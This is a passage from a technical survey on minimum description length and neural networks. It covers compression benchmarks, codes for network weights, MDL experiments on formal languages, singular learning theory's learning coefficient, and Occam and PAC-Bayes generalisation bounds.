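The same choice arises when a language model compresses text. Arithmetic coding turns the model's predictions into a code by representing each text as an interval between 0 and 1. Suppose the text is "ab", and the model gives "a" a probability of 1/2 and then "b" a probability of 1/4. "a" takes the lower half of the range, and "b" takes a quarter of that half, for example from 0.25 to 0.375. In binary, the numbers in that interval are exactly those that begin with 0.010, so the three digits 010 identify the text. The code is always within a bit or two of the ideal length.

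Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, compressed data with models already trained on other text, and kept the weights fixed. Their main test file, enwik9, is the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of the English Wikipedia. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, with and without the weights, which they counted at 16 bits each.

| Compressor | Text only | Text and weights |
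|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2, the method in 7zip | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| Transformer with 3.2 million weights | 17.0 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2 with 7 billion weights | 8.9 | 1,408.9 |
| Chinchilla with 70 billion weights | 8.3 | 14,008.3 |

The largest model compresses the file best if its weights aren't counted, and by far the worst if they are. Llama 2's weights take 14 gigabytes, fourteen times the size of the file. With weights counted, Llama 2 would beat LZMA2 only on more than about 100 gigabytes of similar text. Chinchilla's weights are 126 gigabytes larger, so it would beat Llama 2 only on more than about 21 terabytes. For 10 terabytes of text, Llama 2's weights would make up less than 2% of the message, so the ranking depends on which data the weights are counted against.

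Counting the weights in the compressed size of a one-gigabyte test file seems harsh, since companies train such models on terabytes. But leaving them out is too generous here, because Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, the source of the test file. Part of the file may already be stored in the weights, which the receiver is assumed to have.

That objection is weaker for images and sound, because the developers had not trained the model on them. According to the abstract of Delétang and colleagues' paper, Chinchilla compressed small greyscale image patches to 43.4% of their size and speech to 16.4%, though the figures in the paper's results table are 48.0% and 21.0%. By either set of figures, Chinchilla did better than the specialised formats, PNG for images (58.5%) and FLAC for sound (30.3%). Small transformers trained only on Wikipedia made the images larger.

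More recent rankings of language models also leave out the weights. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) scores each model by its ideal code length for a document, divided by the document's size in bytes so that models that split text into different units can be compared. *Information Capacity* (2025) accounts for size indirectly, by weighing compression against the computation a model needs. These are useful measures of prediction and efficiency, but neither is a description length for a model and its data together.

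### The Hutter Prize counts the decompressor

The Hutter Prize, which the AI researcher Marcus Hutter funds, counts the program that restores the file as part of the compressed size. Contestants compress a file called enwik9. Their programs can't read any other files or use a network or a graphics card, and they must run within 10 gigabytes of memory and a time limit of roughly 50 hours. A contestant who beats the record by x% receives x% of €500,000, provided x is at least 1. The latest record on the prize's main page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, is 110,793,128 bytes, or 11.1% of the original file, which Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll achieved in September 2024.

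In *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, his answers to common questions, Hutter explains that the decompressor's size has to count because a contestant could otherwise hide the file in it, or train a huge network on all of Wikipedia. This rule excludes large pretrained networks but allows large networks that start untrained. Their code is short, and they can learn from the text as they decompress it, which is prequential coding. Delétang and colleagues say this option would have taken a great deal of computation for their models, since the compressor and the decompressor both have to do the training.

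Matt Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* uses the same file and also counts the decompressor, but it sets no such limits on hardware. In the March 2026 version, the top-ranked program is nncp, a transformer that trains on the file while compressing it. Its output takes 106.6 million bytes and its decompressor 0.6 million, for a total of 10.7% of the original size. Compression and decompression each take about 67 hours. Although nncp started untrained, its total is within two percentage points of Llama 2's 8.9%, which excludes 14 gigabytes of weights. It compressed the first tenth of the file alone less well, to 14.9%, probably in part because it had less text over which to spread the bits lost while learning.

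Training on the file does not guarantee a short code. *StateSMix* (2026) describes a small network trained this way that compresses that first tenth to about 27% of its size, whereas the ordinary compression program xz compresses it to 25%.

Contestants may also include pretrained weights if the weights count toward the total size. One submission, *cmix-obias*, contains a small correction network with 23,002 bytes of weights. The network is worth including only if it shortens the rest of the archive by more than that.

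## Does the choice of code for the weights change which network is chosen?

When the message includes the weights, the number of bits they take up depends on how the sender writes numbers. A fixed-width code gives every value the same length. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), Nur Lan, Michal Geyer, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir instead write each weight as a fraction and count the bits in its numerator and denominator.

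The code for a whole number consists of as many 1s as the number has binary digits, then a 0, then the digits themselves. The number 5 is 101 in binary, so its codeword is 1110101. The receiver counts the leading 1s to learn how many digits to expect. A number with b binary digits takes 2b + 1 bits, and a weight takes one more bit for its sign.

Under this code, 1/10 takes 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 bits. The weight 1117/50,000 (0.02234) is less than a quarter as large, but it takes 1 + 23 + 33 = 57 bits because its numerator has 11 binary digits and its denominator has 16. The table compares this code with two common penalties that training programs add to the loss. L1 is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and L2, or weight decay, is the sum of their squares.

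| Weight | L1 | L2 | Fraction code, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 1/10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 13 |
| 127 | 127 | 16,129 | 19 |
| 1117/50,000 | 0.022 | 0.0005 | 57 |

Of the four numbers, 1117/50,000 has the smallest L1 and L2 penalties and 127 has by far the largest. With the fraction code, the description of 127 is a third as long as that of 1117/50,000.

### Hiding information in a small number

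Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, argue that a penalty on the size of weights lets a network "smuggle" information into small, precise values. Their example stores a list of 0s and 1s in one number below 1. Each 0 becomes the digit 1, each 1 becomes the digit 3, and the digits are read as a base-4 fraction. The list 1, 0, 1 becomes 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64, or 55/64. Multiplying by 4 gives 3.4375, whose whole part, 3, gives the first item and whose fractional part holds the rest of the list. As the list grows, the number stays below 1, so its L1 and L2 penalties hardly change, whereas the fraction code adds 8 bits per item.

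Abudy (2025), in *Minimum Description Length for Regularization and Generalization in Neural Networks*, makes the same point with a network that memorises *War and Peace*. Keeping the weights small doesn't prevent memorisation if the network is complex enough. Rewarding sparsity doesn't help either, because the count of non-zero weights is the same whether a weight is 1/10 or 1117/50,000.

Besides closing this loophole, the fraction code discourages memorising data in the weights. Writing N memorised binary digits into a weight takes about 4N bits, since the numerator and the denominator each have about N digits and each digit takes two bits. Sending the digits directly would take N bits. Memorising a random pattern therefore shortens the total description only if the pattern occurs more than four times in the data, even ignoring the bits for the part of the network that reads it back out.

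L2 also corresponds to a code, the one with a fixed spacing and a normal prior that Hinton and van Camp began with. With a spacing of 1/50,000 and a prior of standard deviation 1, that code uses about 16.9 bits for either 1/10 or 1117/50,000, with a difference of less than a hundredth of a bit. An experiment that compares MDL with L2 therefore compares two ways of encoding weights, at least when the networks have the same number of weights.

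### Counting with an LSTM

Lan, Chemla and Katzir tested this on the language aⁿbⁿ, whose strings are some number of a's followed by equally many b's. A network that reads such a string one symbol at a time has to count the a's to know when the string ends. They used an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from one symbol to the next and controls it with gates, which multiply the memory by numbers between 0 and 1.

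They built one LSTM by hand that adds 1 to a counter for each a and subtracts 1 for each b, and it works for strings of any length. This requires large weights, because the gate that preserves the memory has to be almost exactly 1. If the gate's input is 5, its value is 0.993, and a count loses about half its value over 100 symbols, so they used an input of 127.

For comparison, they trained LSTMs of the same size by gradient descent with 3,360 combinations of settings, including L1 and L2 penalties. The network that did best on validation data was trained on strings with at most 21 a's. It correctly handled strings with up to 72 a's, but at 73 its count had drifted so far that it accepted a string with one b missing.

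Lan and colleagues then evaluated several objectives at each network and at points around it. The table gives the lowest value in each neighbourhood, with the penalties multiplied by 0.1.

| Objective | Around the hand-built network | Around the best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| Cross-entropy plus L1 | 250 | 16.7 |
| Cross-entropy plus L2 | 37,200 | 42.3 |
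| Description length, in bits | 3,920 | 5,880 |

L1 and L2 favour the network that miscounts, while the fraction code favours the one that counts correctly. A multiplier of 0.1 is very large when the cross-entropy is only 0.358, but the hand-built network would also have lost with a smaller one. Another trained network had much smaller weights and a slightly lower cross-entropy, 0.357, so it scores better with any positive multiplier. It could fit the training strings better than the correct probabilities do because a random sample never matches those probabilities exactly.

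Lan and colleagues also report that the hand-built network has the lowest description length in its neighbourhood. This is weak evidence, because the network consists of round numbers such as 0, 127 and 254, and a step in a random direction turns many of them into fractions with longer codes. Almost any network made of round numbers would have the shortest description in its neighbourhood, even one that gets the language wrong.

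Comparing the two networks tells us more, though the comparison favours the one built by hand with the code in mind. For the hand-built network, Lan and colleagues chose 127 over 128 because it takes two fewer bits. They converted each of the trained network's weights to the nearest fraction with a denominator of at most 1,000, which can take up to 43 bits even for a weight below 1. Coarser fractions might have worked as well and narrowed the 1,960-bit gap. They acknowledged that some network with worse predictions might have a shorter description than theirs, but thought this unlikely under a reasonable code.

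### Six languages, starting from the right answer

Testing an objective properly would mean scoring every possible network, which is infeasible. Abudy instead proposes starting the search at a network known to be correct and checking whether optimizing the objective preserves it. The motivation comes from linguistics, where Noam Chomsky argued in the 1950s and 1960s that a theory of language needs a measure for choosing between grammars.

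Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, ran this test on six artificial languages. Two of them, aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ, require counting. Dyck-1 consists of correctly nested brackets, and Dyck-2 has two kinds of bracket, so the network has to track which kind was opened last. The others are a language of arithmetic expressions and a toy fragment of English. For each language, they had a correct reference network, either hand-built or from earlier work.

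Their main search method was a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the ones with better scores, so it doesn't need a slope. They ran it with the fraction code, L1, L2 or no penalty. In one experiment, the algorithm could change both the connections and the weights, and in another only the weights.

With L1, L2 or no penalty, the search moved away from the correct networks towards ones that only approximate the language. On four of the six languages, the networks chosen under L1 and L2 had a lower training loss and smaller weights than the reference network, so no multiplier on the penalty would have made the reference score better. A different multiplier might have done so on the other two languages.

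Abudy and colleagues conclude that MDL favours perfect solutions over approximations, but Dyck-2 is a clear exception. The reference network takes 579 bits. When the search could change the connections, MDL chose a 327-bit network whose loss on test strings was 2.0% above the optimum. When only the weights could change, it chose a 490-bit network whose loss was 0.0% above the optimum. The network that MDL chose for the toy English was also imperfect, because it gave a probability of zero to something that did occur.

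The Dyck-2 result is what MDL should produce with limited data. The smaller network saves 252 bits. If its predictions are also about 2% worse on the training strings, the reference network becomes the better choice only once those strings take more than 252 ÷ 0.02 = 12,600 bits to encode. Below that, the bits saved by leaving out a correct stack outweigh the loss in prediction. Whether MDL selects the correct grammar therefore depends on the amount of data as well as on the code.

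For comparison, *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* used much more data for Dyck-2. A hand-built network with a stack had a total description length of 147,804 bits, and the best network that the genetic search found had 148,497. The hand-built network was correct and scored 693 bits better on the objective, but the search failed to find it.

The earlier work by Lan and coworkers partly answers the objection that Abudy and colleagues start from the solution. Its searches started from random networks and found small networks for several languages, including aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ. These networks were transparent enough for Lan and coworkers to prove them correct on strings of any length. The objection still applies to Dyck-2. In general, a search that leaves a correct network shows that another network scores better, but a search that stays may have missed a wrong network with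 a better score.

Abudy and colleagues also trained from the reference networks by gradient descent, with L1, L2 or no penalty, and training again moved away from the correct solutions. They left out the fraction code because its length changes too abruptly for gradient descent. Changing a weight from 0.1 (1/10) to 0.1001 (1001/10,000) lengthens its codeword from 13 bits to 51, and the next small change may shorten it again. They tried MDL only with a genetic algorithm, so their conclusion that it works "independently of the optimization algorithm" has less support than it seems to.

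The tasks also favour the fraction code, because a short grammar generates each language and so a solution made of a few round numbers exists. Nobody knows whether natural language or photographs have solutions like that. The notation for numbers matters most when descriptions are short, as does the choice of programming language in Kolmogorov complexity, and these networks take only hundreds of bits to describe.

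### When small weights can't be precise

The smuggling argument depends on weights that are both small and precise. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) rules these out by making every weight a multiple of a fixed step δ. The networks are looped transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly until they halt, so they can carry out any computation. Musat proves that for complicated functions the smallest possible L1 or L2 penalty is proportional to K / log₂ K, where K is the length of the shortest program that computes the function.

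One half of the proof turns a network into a short program. If we measure L1 in units of δ and L2 in units of δ², every non-zero weight adds at least one unit to the penalty, so a network with a penalty of N units has at most N non-zero weights. Giving the position of each non-zero weight takes about log₂ N bits, and giving all their values takes a number of bits proportional to N, for a total of roughly N log₂ N bits.

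The other half turns a program into a network with a small penalty. The positions of the non-zero entries in a large matrix encode the program. Their values don't matter, so each can be as small as the step allows. For a long enough program of n bits, about n / log₂ n non-zero entries are enough. The rest of the network reads the matrix and runs the program. It also grows with the program, but more slowly than n / log₂ n, so it adds little to the penalty for long programs. This is the extreme case of the pruned networks described earlier, where the positions of the surviving weights took more bits than their values.

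So a penalty on size can favour simple programs, which weakens any general claim that L1 and L2 measure the wrong thing. But the theorem doesn't overturn the experiments. With a step of 1/50,000, L1 still penalises 1/10 more than 1117/50,000, because it counts the first as 5,000 steps and the second as 1,117. The equivalence holds only at the lowest penalty for a given function, and only in the limit of complicated functions. A program of a million bits is still far from that limit, since the formula n / log₂ n gives about 50,000 non-zero weights, whereas the matrix in Musat's construction has about 375,000. Musat notes that the result concerns the best possible networks and doesn't describe what training finds.

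The penalty is also not a code length in this setting. Musat shows that if the probability of a function falls exponentially with its penalty, the probabilities add up to infinity, whatever the rate. The number of functions with a penalty of N grows so fast that no code that uses a fixed number of bits per unit of penalty can satisfy the Kraft inequality. Weight decay corresponds to a code only when the sender and receiver have agreed on the network's size.

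### A bit count that gradient descent can follow

In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) tried to combine the fraction code's measure of complexity, which recognises any regularity, with the smooth loss of weight decay. They use a variational code whose prior, like Hinton and van Camp's, is an adjustable mixture of normal distributions, and each group of weights shares one mixture. If many weights in a group take the same few values, the mixture can form narrow peaks around them, and the weights then take few bits, whether the values are large or small.

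Shaw and colleagues prove that with enough layers and memory, the shortest code of this kind is at most a constant longer than the best two-part code based on programs. Their proof puts a program in extra tokens at the start of the transformer's input, while the other weights act as an interpreter. The interpreter has a fixed size, so it adds only a constant, and each bit of the program adds one bit to the code. The same function can take more or fewer bits to describe depending on where the network stores it. When they considered storing the program in the weights of the feedforward layers instead, with similar compression techniques, their bound grew with the square of the program's length.

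To test the objective in practice, they trained transformers on parity, which means deciding whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s, and tested them on longer sequences than those in the training data. They also set the weights of one network by hand, using a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights.

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the weights | Bits for the training labels | Accuracy on longer sequences |
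|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Labels only | not counted | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Variational code | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | Variational code | 870 | 0 | 100% |

The objective is much lower for the network that generalises, but training from random weights ended at a value about 3,000 times higher than that network's. The trained network labelled all the training sequences correctly but did little better than guessing on longer ones.

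To find out why, Shaw and colleagues trained a two-layer network on the simpler task of reproducing its input. The adjustable prior collapsed into a single peak, whereas the prior in their hand-made solution had several narrow ones. With a single peak, weights that need different values can't all have short codewords. They suggest looking for training methods that prevent this collapse, or for other codes with the same guarantee. Making the code differentiable therefore didn't solve the search problem, even on a task for which an 870-bit network exists.

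## Can a network with millions of parameters be a simple model?

The half-logarithm rule assigned 7.9 million bits to a network with a million weights and 60,000 training examples, assuming that the data determine every weight. But large changes to a neural network's weights can leave its predictions unchanged.

The smallest example has two layers of one unit each and computes y = w₁w₂x plus noise. Only the product of the weights matters, so 0.5 and 0.8 give the same predictions as 0.4 and 1. If the noise has standard deviation 1 and x² averages 1, the Fisher information matrix is

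[ w₂², w₁w₂ ; w₁w₂, w₁² ]

Its determinant, w₂²w₁² − (w₁w₂)², is zero for every setting of the weights. The evidence formula contains the logarithm of the determinant's square root, so here it gives a description length of minus infinity.

Statisticians call a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite, which means that every small change to the parameters has a detectable effect. All other models are singular. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) lists neural networks, mixtures of normal distributions and Boltzmann machines among the singular ones. For instance, if a hidden unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the network's output. Larger networks have more of this freedom.

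### Counting the settings that fit

When many weight settings fit the data about equally well, a sender who doesn't care which one the receiver uses can specify the whole set instead of a single setting. If the set fills a fraction f of the weight space, specifying it takes −log₂ f bits. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) use this idea in *The Local Learning Coefficient* to measure the complexity of a trained network. They measure how quickly the volume of the region around the trained weights where the average loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks as ε decreases.

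For n examples, a natural tolerance is an excess loss of 1/n nats per example. This adds up to 1 nat, or 1.4 bits, over the whole data set, which is about the rounding loss from the best grid for a coin's bias.

For small ε, the volume is approximately

V(ε) = c ε^λ (ln 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient and the whole number m is its multiplicity. When m is 1, halving the tolerance takes λ more bits. In a regular model with k parameters the region is an ellipsoid, its volume is proportional to ε^(k/2), and λ is k/2.

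The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory around this exponent. He proved that for large n the code length based on Bayesian evidence exceeds the best fit's by

λ log₂ n − (m−1) log₂ ln n + a term that doesn't grow with n

For a regular model, the λ log₂ n term equals the (k/2) log₂ n of BIC. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that λ is below k/2 whenever the best parameter settings form a curve or a surface instead of isolated points.

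The coefficient is easy to calculate when the excess loss is a product of powers of the weights. A weight raised to the power 2j contributes 1/(2j). The smallest contribution is λ, and m is the number of weights that make this contribution. If the excess loss is w₁²w₂⁴, the contributions are 1/2 and 1/4, so λ is 1/4. Other losses need a change of coordinates to put them into this form. Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that such a change always exists, but finding it is usually very hard.

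### Two weights for less than the price of one

Suppose y doesn't depend on x, so the true value of w₁w₂ is zero. The excess loss is then ½w₁²w₂². Each weight gives 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. For a million examples, the two leading terms come to 10.0 − 3.8, or about 6 bits. Two ordinary parameters would take about 20 bits.

The leading terms omit a constant, but for this model the exact area is easy to compute. If both weights range from −1 to 1, the settings that fit form a cross along the two axes, which covers a fraction δ(1 + ln 1/δ) of the square, where δ = √(2/n). The table gives −log₂ of that fraction and the corresponding figures for a line with an unknown slope and for a line with an unknown slope and intercept. In each case the true values are zero, and x averages zero.

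| Examples | Slope a | Slope w₁w₂ | Slope and intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 6.0 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 3.7 | 12.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.5 | 6.5 | 19.3 |

The two-weight model takes fewer bits than the one-weight model because of its prior, although both can express the same lines. If w₁ and w₂ are spread evenly between −1 and 1, their product is usually close to zero, so slopes near zero get short codewords. Slopes further than 0.37 from zero get longer codewords than they would if the slope itself were spread evenly. If the true slope were 0.5, the cross would become a hyperbola, m would drop to 1, and the two-weight model would take half a bit more than the one-weight model.

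The complexity of a singular model depends on the data, whereas in a regular model the learning coefficient λ depends only on the number of parameters, as *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) points out.

### A code that names distributions

Watanabe's formula concerns Bayesian evidence, not a message that includes a model. *Simple versus Short*, a 2024 forum post, suggested that singular learning theory could also give a correct treatment of MDL. In October 2025 Einar Urdshals, Edmund Lau and three colleagues proved a version of this for two-part codes. They showed that some two-part code has an average overhead, relative to a sender who knows the true distribution, of λ log n − (m−1) log log n plus a bounded term.

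1. The sender and receiver draw up a list of distributions from the class, such that every distribution in the class is within about 1/n of one on the list. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
2. They give each distribution on the list a codeword of length −log₂ f, where f is the fraction of weight space that produces something within about 1/n of it.
3. The sender finds the distribution that fits the data best and transmits the codeword of the nearest one on the list.
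4. The sender encodes the data with that distribution.

If the distributions on the list are far enough apart, their regions of weight space don't overlap. The fractions then add up to at most 1, so the codewords satisfy the Kraft inequality. The message doesn't identify a particular setting of the weights, because settings that make the same predictions share a codeword. A grid of rounded weights would give separate codewords to thousands of these settings.

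The overhead comes from a longer data part and from the codeword. Watanabe had shown that the best-fitting distribution is typically within about 1/n of the truth. The nearest distribution on the list is then about as close, so using it lengthens the data part by an amount that doesn't grow with n. The region of weight space around this distribution has the same volume as the region around the truth, up to a constant factor, so its codeword is about λ log n − (m−1) log log n long.

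The argument replaces one distribution with a nearby one several times. This isn't generally valid when the divergence measures closeness, because two distributions can each be close to a third and still be far from each other. Urdshals and colleagues therefore assume that there are finitely many possible outcomes and that no model gives any of them a probability below some fixed minimum. The divergence then behaves like a squared distance.

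A tolerance of 1/n is right for small models. Making the list 100 times coarser shortens the codeword by only 3.3 bits when λ is 1/2, but the data may take about 144 more bits. When λ is 500, the codeword is 3,300 bits shorter, so the coarser list is better. The theorem holds for both lists because its bounded term includes any difference that doesn't grow with n. For a large network, that term could amount to thousands of bits.

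### Measuring the coefficient by shaking the weights

Nobody can compute the volume for a network with millions of weights, so Lau and colleagues estimate λ with a random walk that starts at the trained weights. Each step moves the weights down the slope of the loss on a small batch of data, pulls them slightly back towards the starting point and adds random noise. This procedure is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). The estimate is

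λ = nβ × (average loss during the walk − loss at the start)

where β controls how strongly the loss restrains the walk. After a while, the walk visits settings with a probability proportional to e^(−nβ × excess loss). If the volume within ε grows as ε^λ, the average excess loss under that distribution is exactly λ/(nβ). A weight that doesn't affect the predictions can drift without raising the loss, so it adds nothing to the estimate.

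Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in a row. Aoyagi had worked out the true coefficients for these networks, and the method's estimates were close to them at sizes up to 100 million weights.

Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, got a much worse result on tiny networks. Their algorithm finds the exact coefficient for any polynomial in two variables. They applied it to networks with two parameters, which every layer reuses, at the point where the output is zero. With squared activations, the coefficient falls from 3/4 with one layer to 3/124 with five. The random walk underestimated the coefficient every time, by 9.7% with one layer and 75.2% with five. They ran the random walk with the same settings throughout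 and note that it is sensitive to them, so better settings might have narrowed the gap.

Bad settings can also be hard to notice. *From Global to Local* (2025) compared versions of the walk and found that the plain version can return plausible but wrong values when its steps are too large. A version that adapts the step size to each weight instead fails with numerical errors, which alert the user to the problem.

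### Compressing the Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues used an adaptive version to test whether networks with a higher learning coefficient are harder to compress. They studied Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, all trained on the same text in the same order. For each size, they used checkpoints saved between 2,000 and 90,000 training steps, leaving out later ones because the original training runs seemed unstable. A single estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

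Their main compression method was quantisation, which rounds every weight to one of a few evenly spaced values. They cut off extreme weights at whichever limit did the least damage, then recorded the smallest number of values that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5. Across a range of checkpoints in each model, this number rose linearly with the estimated coefficient, and the linear fit explained at least 98% of the variation.

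The fits leave out some checkpoints, so the 98% applies only to the stretches that look straight. At 90,000 steps, the quantisation method failed completely on the models with 14 and 70 million weights. When Urdshals and colleagues set the limit at the largest weight instead of choosing it to reduce the damage, the number of levels still rose with the coefficient, but straight lines fitted the results less well.

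| Way of damaging the model | Relation to the estimated coefficient |
|---|---|
| Quantisation with the best limit | Linear over a range of checkpoints, at least 98% of variation explained |
| Quantisation with the largest weight as the limit | Rising, with worse linear fits |
| Replacing weight matrices with smaller factors | Mostly rising, but flat late in training for the largest model |
| Random noise in proportion to each weight | Models with higher coefficients mostly tolerated less noise |
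| Random noise of the same size for every weight | No simple pattern |
| Removing random attention heads, then retraining | Curves too uneven to compare |

The quantisation results support the theory less than the 98% suggests. Both the coefficient and the number of levels rose during training, and plotting the number of levels against training steps gave similar curves. Anything else that grows steadily over the same checkpoints would correlate with compressibility. Comparing different models at the same stage of training would be a stronger test, but Urdshals and colleagues compare only within one model at a time because they expect estimation errors to differ between models.

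The straight lines also relate the coefficient to a different quantity than the theory does. The argument that connects λ to quantisation is that a grid cell should have about the same volume as the region of weights that fit. This gives

bits per weight ≈ (λ / number of weights) × log₂(1/ε)

The number of bits is the logarithm of the number of levels, so by this formula the logarithm should rise in a straight line and the number of levels should curve upwards. Over a short range, a straight line and an upward curve are hard to tell apart.

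A cell with the same volume as the region may also not fit inside it. In the w₁w₂ model with a million examples, a square with the same area as the cross is fairly large, and its corners stick out between the arms. With the largest square cell that fits, the two weights take 9.5 bits, which is 3 bits more than the area of the cross implies and the same as a single ordinary slope. Rounding each weight separately therefore can't reach the length given by the theorem, even in a model this simple.

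Urdshals and colleagues call the size of their estimates unrealistic. For models with millions to billions of weights, the coefficients came out in the hundreds. With a billion examples, a coefficient of 500 would correspond to about 15,000 bits, less than two kilobytes, for everything a language model has learned. With the same coefficient and a loss increase of 0.5, the formula above gives less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight for the largest model. The theory supports only one value of β, but that value didn't give stable estimates, so Urdshals and colleagues used another. They assume the resulting error affects all checkpoints of a model alike.

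Nobody can check this directly, because the true coefficient of a large transformer is unknown. The exact algorithm of Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues handles only two parameters. For networks with one hidden layer, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper limits on the coefficient at singular points, where an earlier formula doesn't apply. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), a study of how models learn to close brackets, ran the walk with an nβ of 1.77, compared with 30 for Pythia, and a pull towards the starting point that was thousands of times weaker. It also counted only the loss on closing brackets, so its coefficients aren't on the same scale as Pythia's.

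### Text is not a series of coin tosses

The theorem also assumes that examples are independent, but each word in a text depends on the words before it. Urdshals and colleagues treat each block of text that fits into the model's context window as one example. This is reasonable for the first stage of training, which presents the blocks separately, but they say that their framework doesn't yet explain abilities gained in later fine-tuning. Another assumption in the proof is that the true distribution belongs to the model class, which is unrealistic for a language model trained on internet text.

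A more basic difficulty is that λ describes the limit of infinitely many examples. Suppose the excess loss is w₁² + 10⁻¹²w₂², with both weights between −1 and 1. The model is regular, so λ is 1. But with a million examples, even the largest change to w₂ adds only about a millionth of a bit to the total code length, so the data leave w₂ undetermined and the model behaves as if λ were 1/2. A trained network may have many weights that matter this little, and the exact λ would include each of them in full.

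*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) avoids the limit by estimating the volume at a fixed tolerance. Its method measures how much the predictions change instead of how much the loss rises, so the network doesn't have to be at a minimum, and it needs only a few samples. But the volume depends on how one writes down the weights. Doubling the weights going into a unit and halving those coming out can leave the function unchanged but alter the volume. By contrast, Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates.

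### Simple for this network

A function can have a low coefficient without being simple in Kolmogorov's sense of having a short program. Lau and colleagues show this with a model that has one weight w between 0 and 1. Its output is w⁸ times a simple function plus (1 − w⁸) times a random lookup table. The coefficient is 1/16 near w = 0, where the model computes the lookup table and w⁸ barely changes, and 1/2 near w = 1, where it computes the simple function. With a million examples, the leading term is 1.2 bits for the lookup table and 10 bits for the simple function.

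Lau and colleagues give the example in reply to Joar Skalse, who objected in 2023 that singular learning theory can't explain why networks learn simple functions. They accept that a preference for low coefficients explains nothing by itself, since the coefficient only measures how easily a given architecture can express a function. They think real networks may behave better than their example, because weights in a network act more like the source code of a program than like a dial between two ready-made functions. That is a guess, but constructions by Musat and by Shaw and colleagues, which store programs in a transformer's weights or input, make it more plausible.

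Robustness can also lower the coefficient without making the network smaller. A comment on *Simple versus Short* gives the example of a layer that corrects errors made by earlier layers. The earlier weights can then vary more without affecting the output, even though the network needs extra machinery to correct the errors.

How much the coefficient affects the choice of solution depends on the amount of data. Suppose one setting of a network has a coefficient of 10 and a loss 0.001 above the minimum, while another has a coefficient of 100 and reaches the minimum. If we count only the leading terms, the first setting has the shorter description until there are about 1.3 million examples. Watanabe's theory describes such switches for Bayesian learning, and researchers have seen a similar pattern in a small network trained by gradient descent, whose loss fell in steps while its coefficient rose.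 *Math for AI safety* lists as a central open question whether the same geometry determines which solutions gradient descent finds in general.

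## Does the model that compresses best also generalise best?

If the code is fixed before anyone sees the training data, a model with a short description has a guaranteed upper bound on its error on new data. The bound doesn't require any model to be true, and it applies to neural networks as well as to simple models of coin flips. But a model with a higher bound can still predict better.

### The Occam bound

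If a classifier is wrong on a fraction R of all possible examples, its measured error on n independent examples will usually be close to R. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the chance that the measured error is more than t below R is at most e^(−2nt²). With 60,000 examples, a classifier chosen before seeing them has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of a measured error more than one percentage point below R.

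Training chooses the classifier after looking at the data, and among enough candidates some will look much better than they are. A code for the candidates limits how often this happens. Let δ be the total risk of being misled that we accept, and give a model with an L-bit codeword the share δ × 2^(−L) of it. By the Kraft inequality, the shares add up to at most δ. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to a model's share and solving for t gives the Occam bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the code satisfies

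test error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

The convolutional network that Li and colleagues trained in a random subspace took 9,280 bits to specify. With 60,000 training images and δ = 0.05, the gap between its test and training error is at most √(6,435/120,000), or 0.23. If the network gets 10% of the training images wrong, it gets at most 33% of new ones wrong, compared with 90% for guessing. Using 8 bits per coordinate instead of 32 lowers this limit on the gap to 0.12. The calculation depends on the bits needed to specify the network's 44,426 weights, not on the number of weights.

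For a model with a million weights at 32 bits each, the bound on the gap is 13.6, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1. The bound stops being useful once the model takes about 2.9 bits per training example. A lookup table for ten-way labels takes 3.3 bits per example, so the bound guarantees nothing for a model that memorises the labels.

### A divergence in place of a length

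PAC-Bayes bounds extend this to a distribution over networks. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) They use the divergence from the variational code, in natural units, where the Occam bound has L ln 2. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, give David McAllester's version:

average test error ≤ average training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1))

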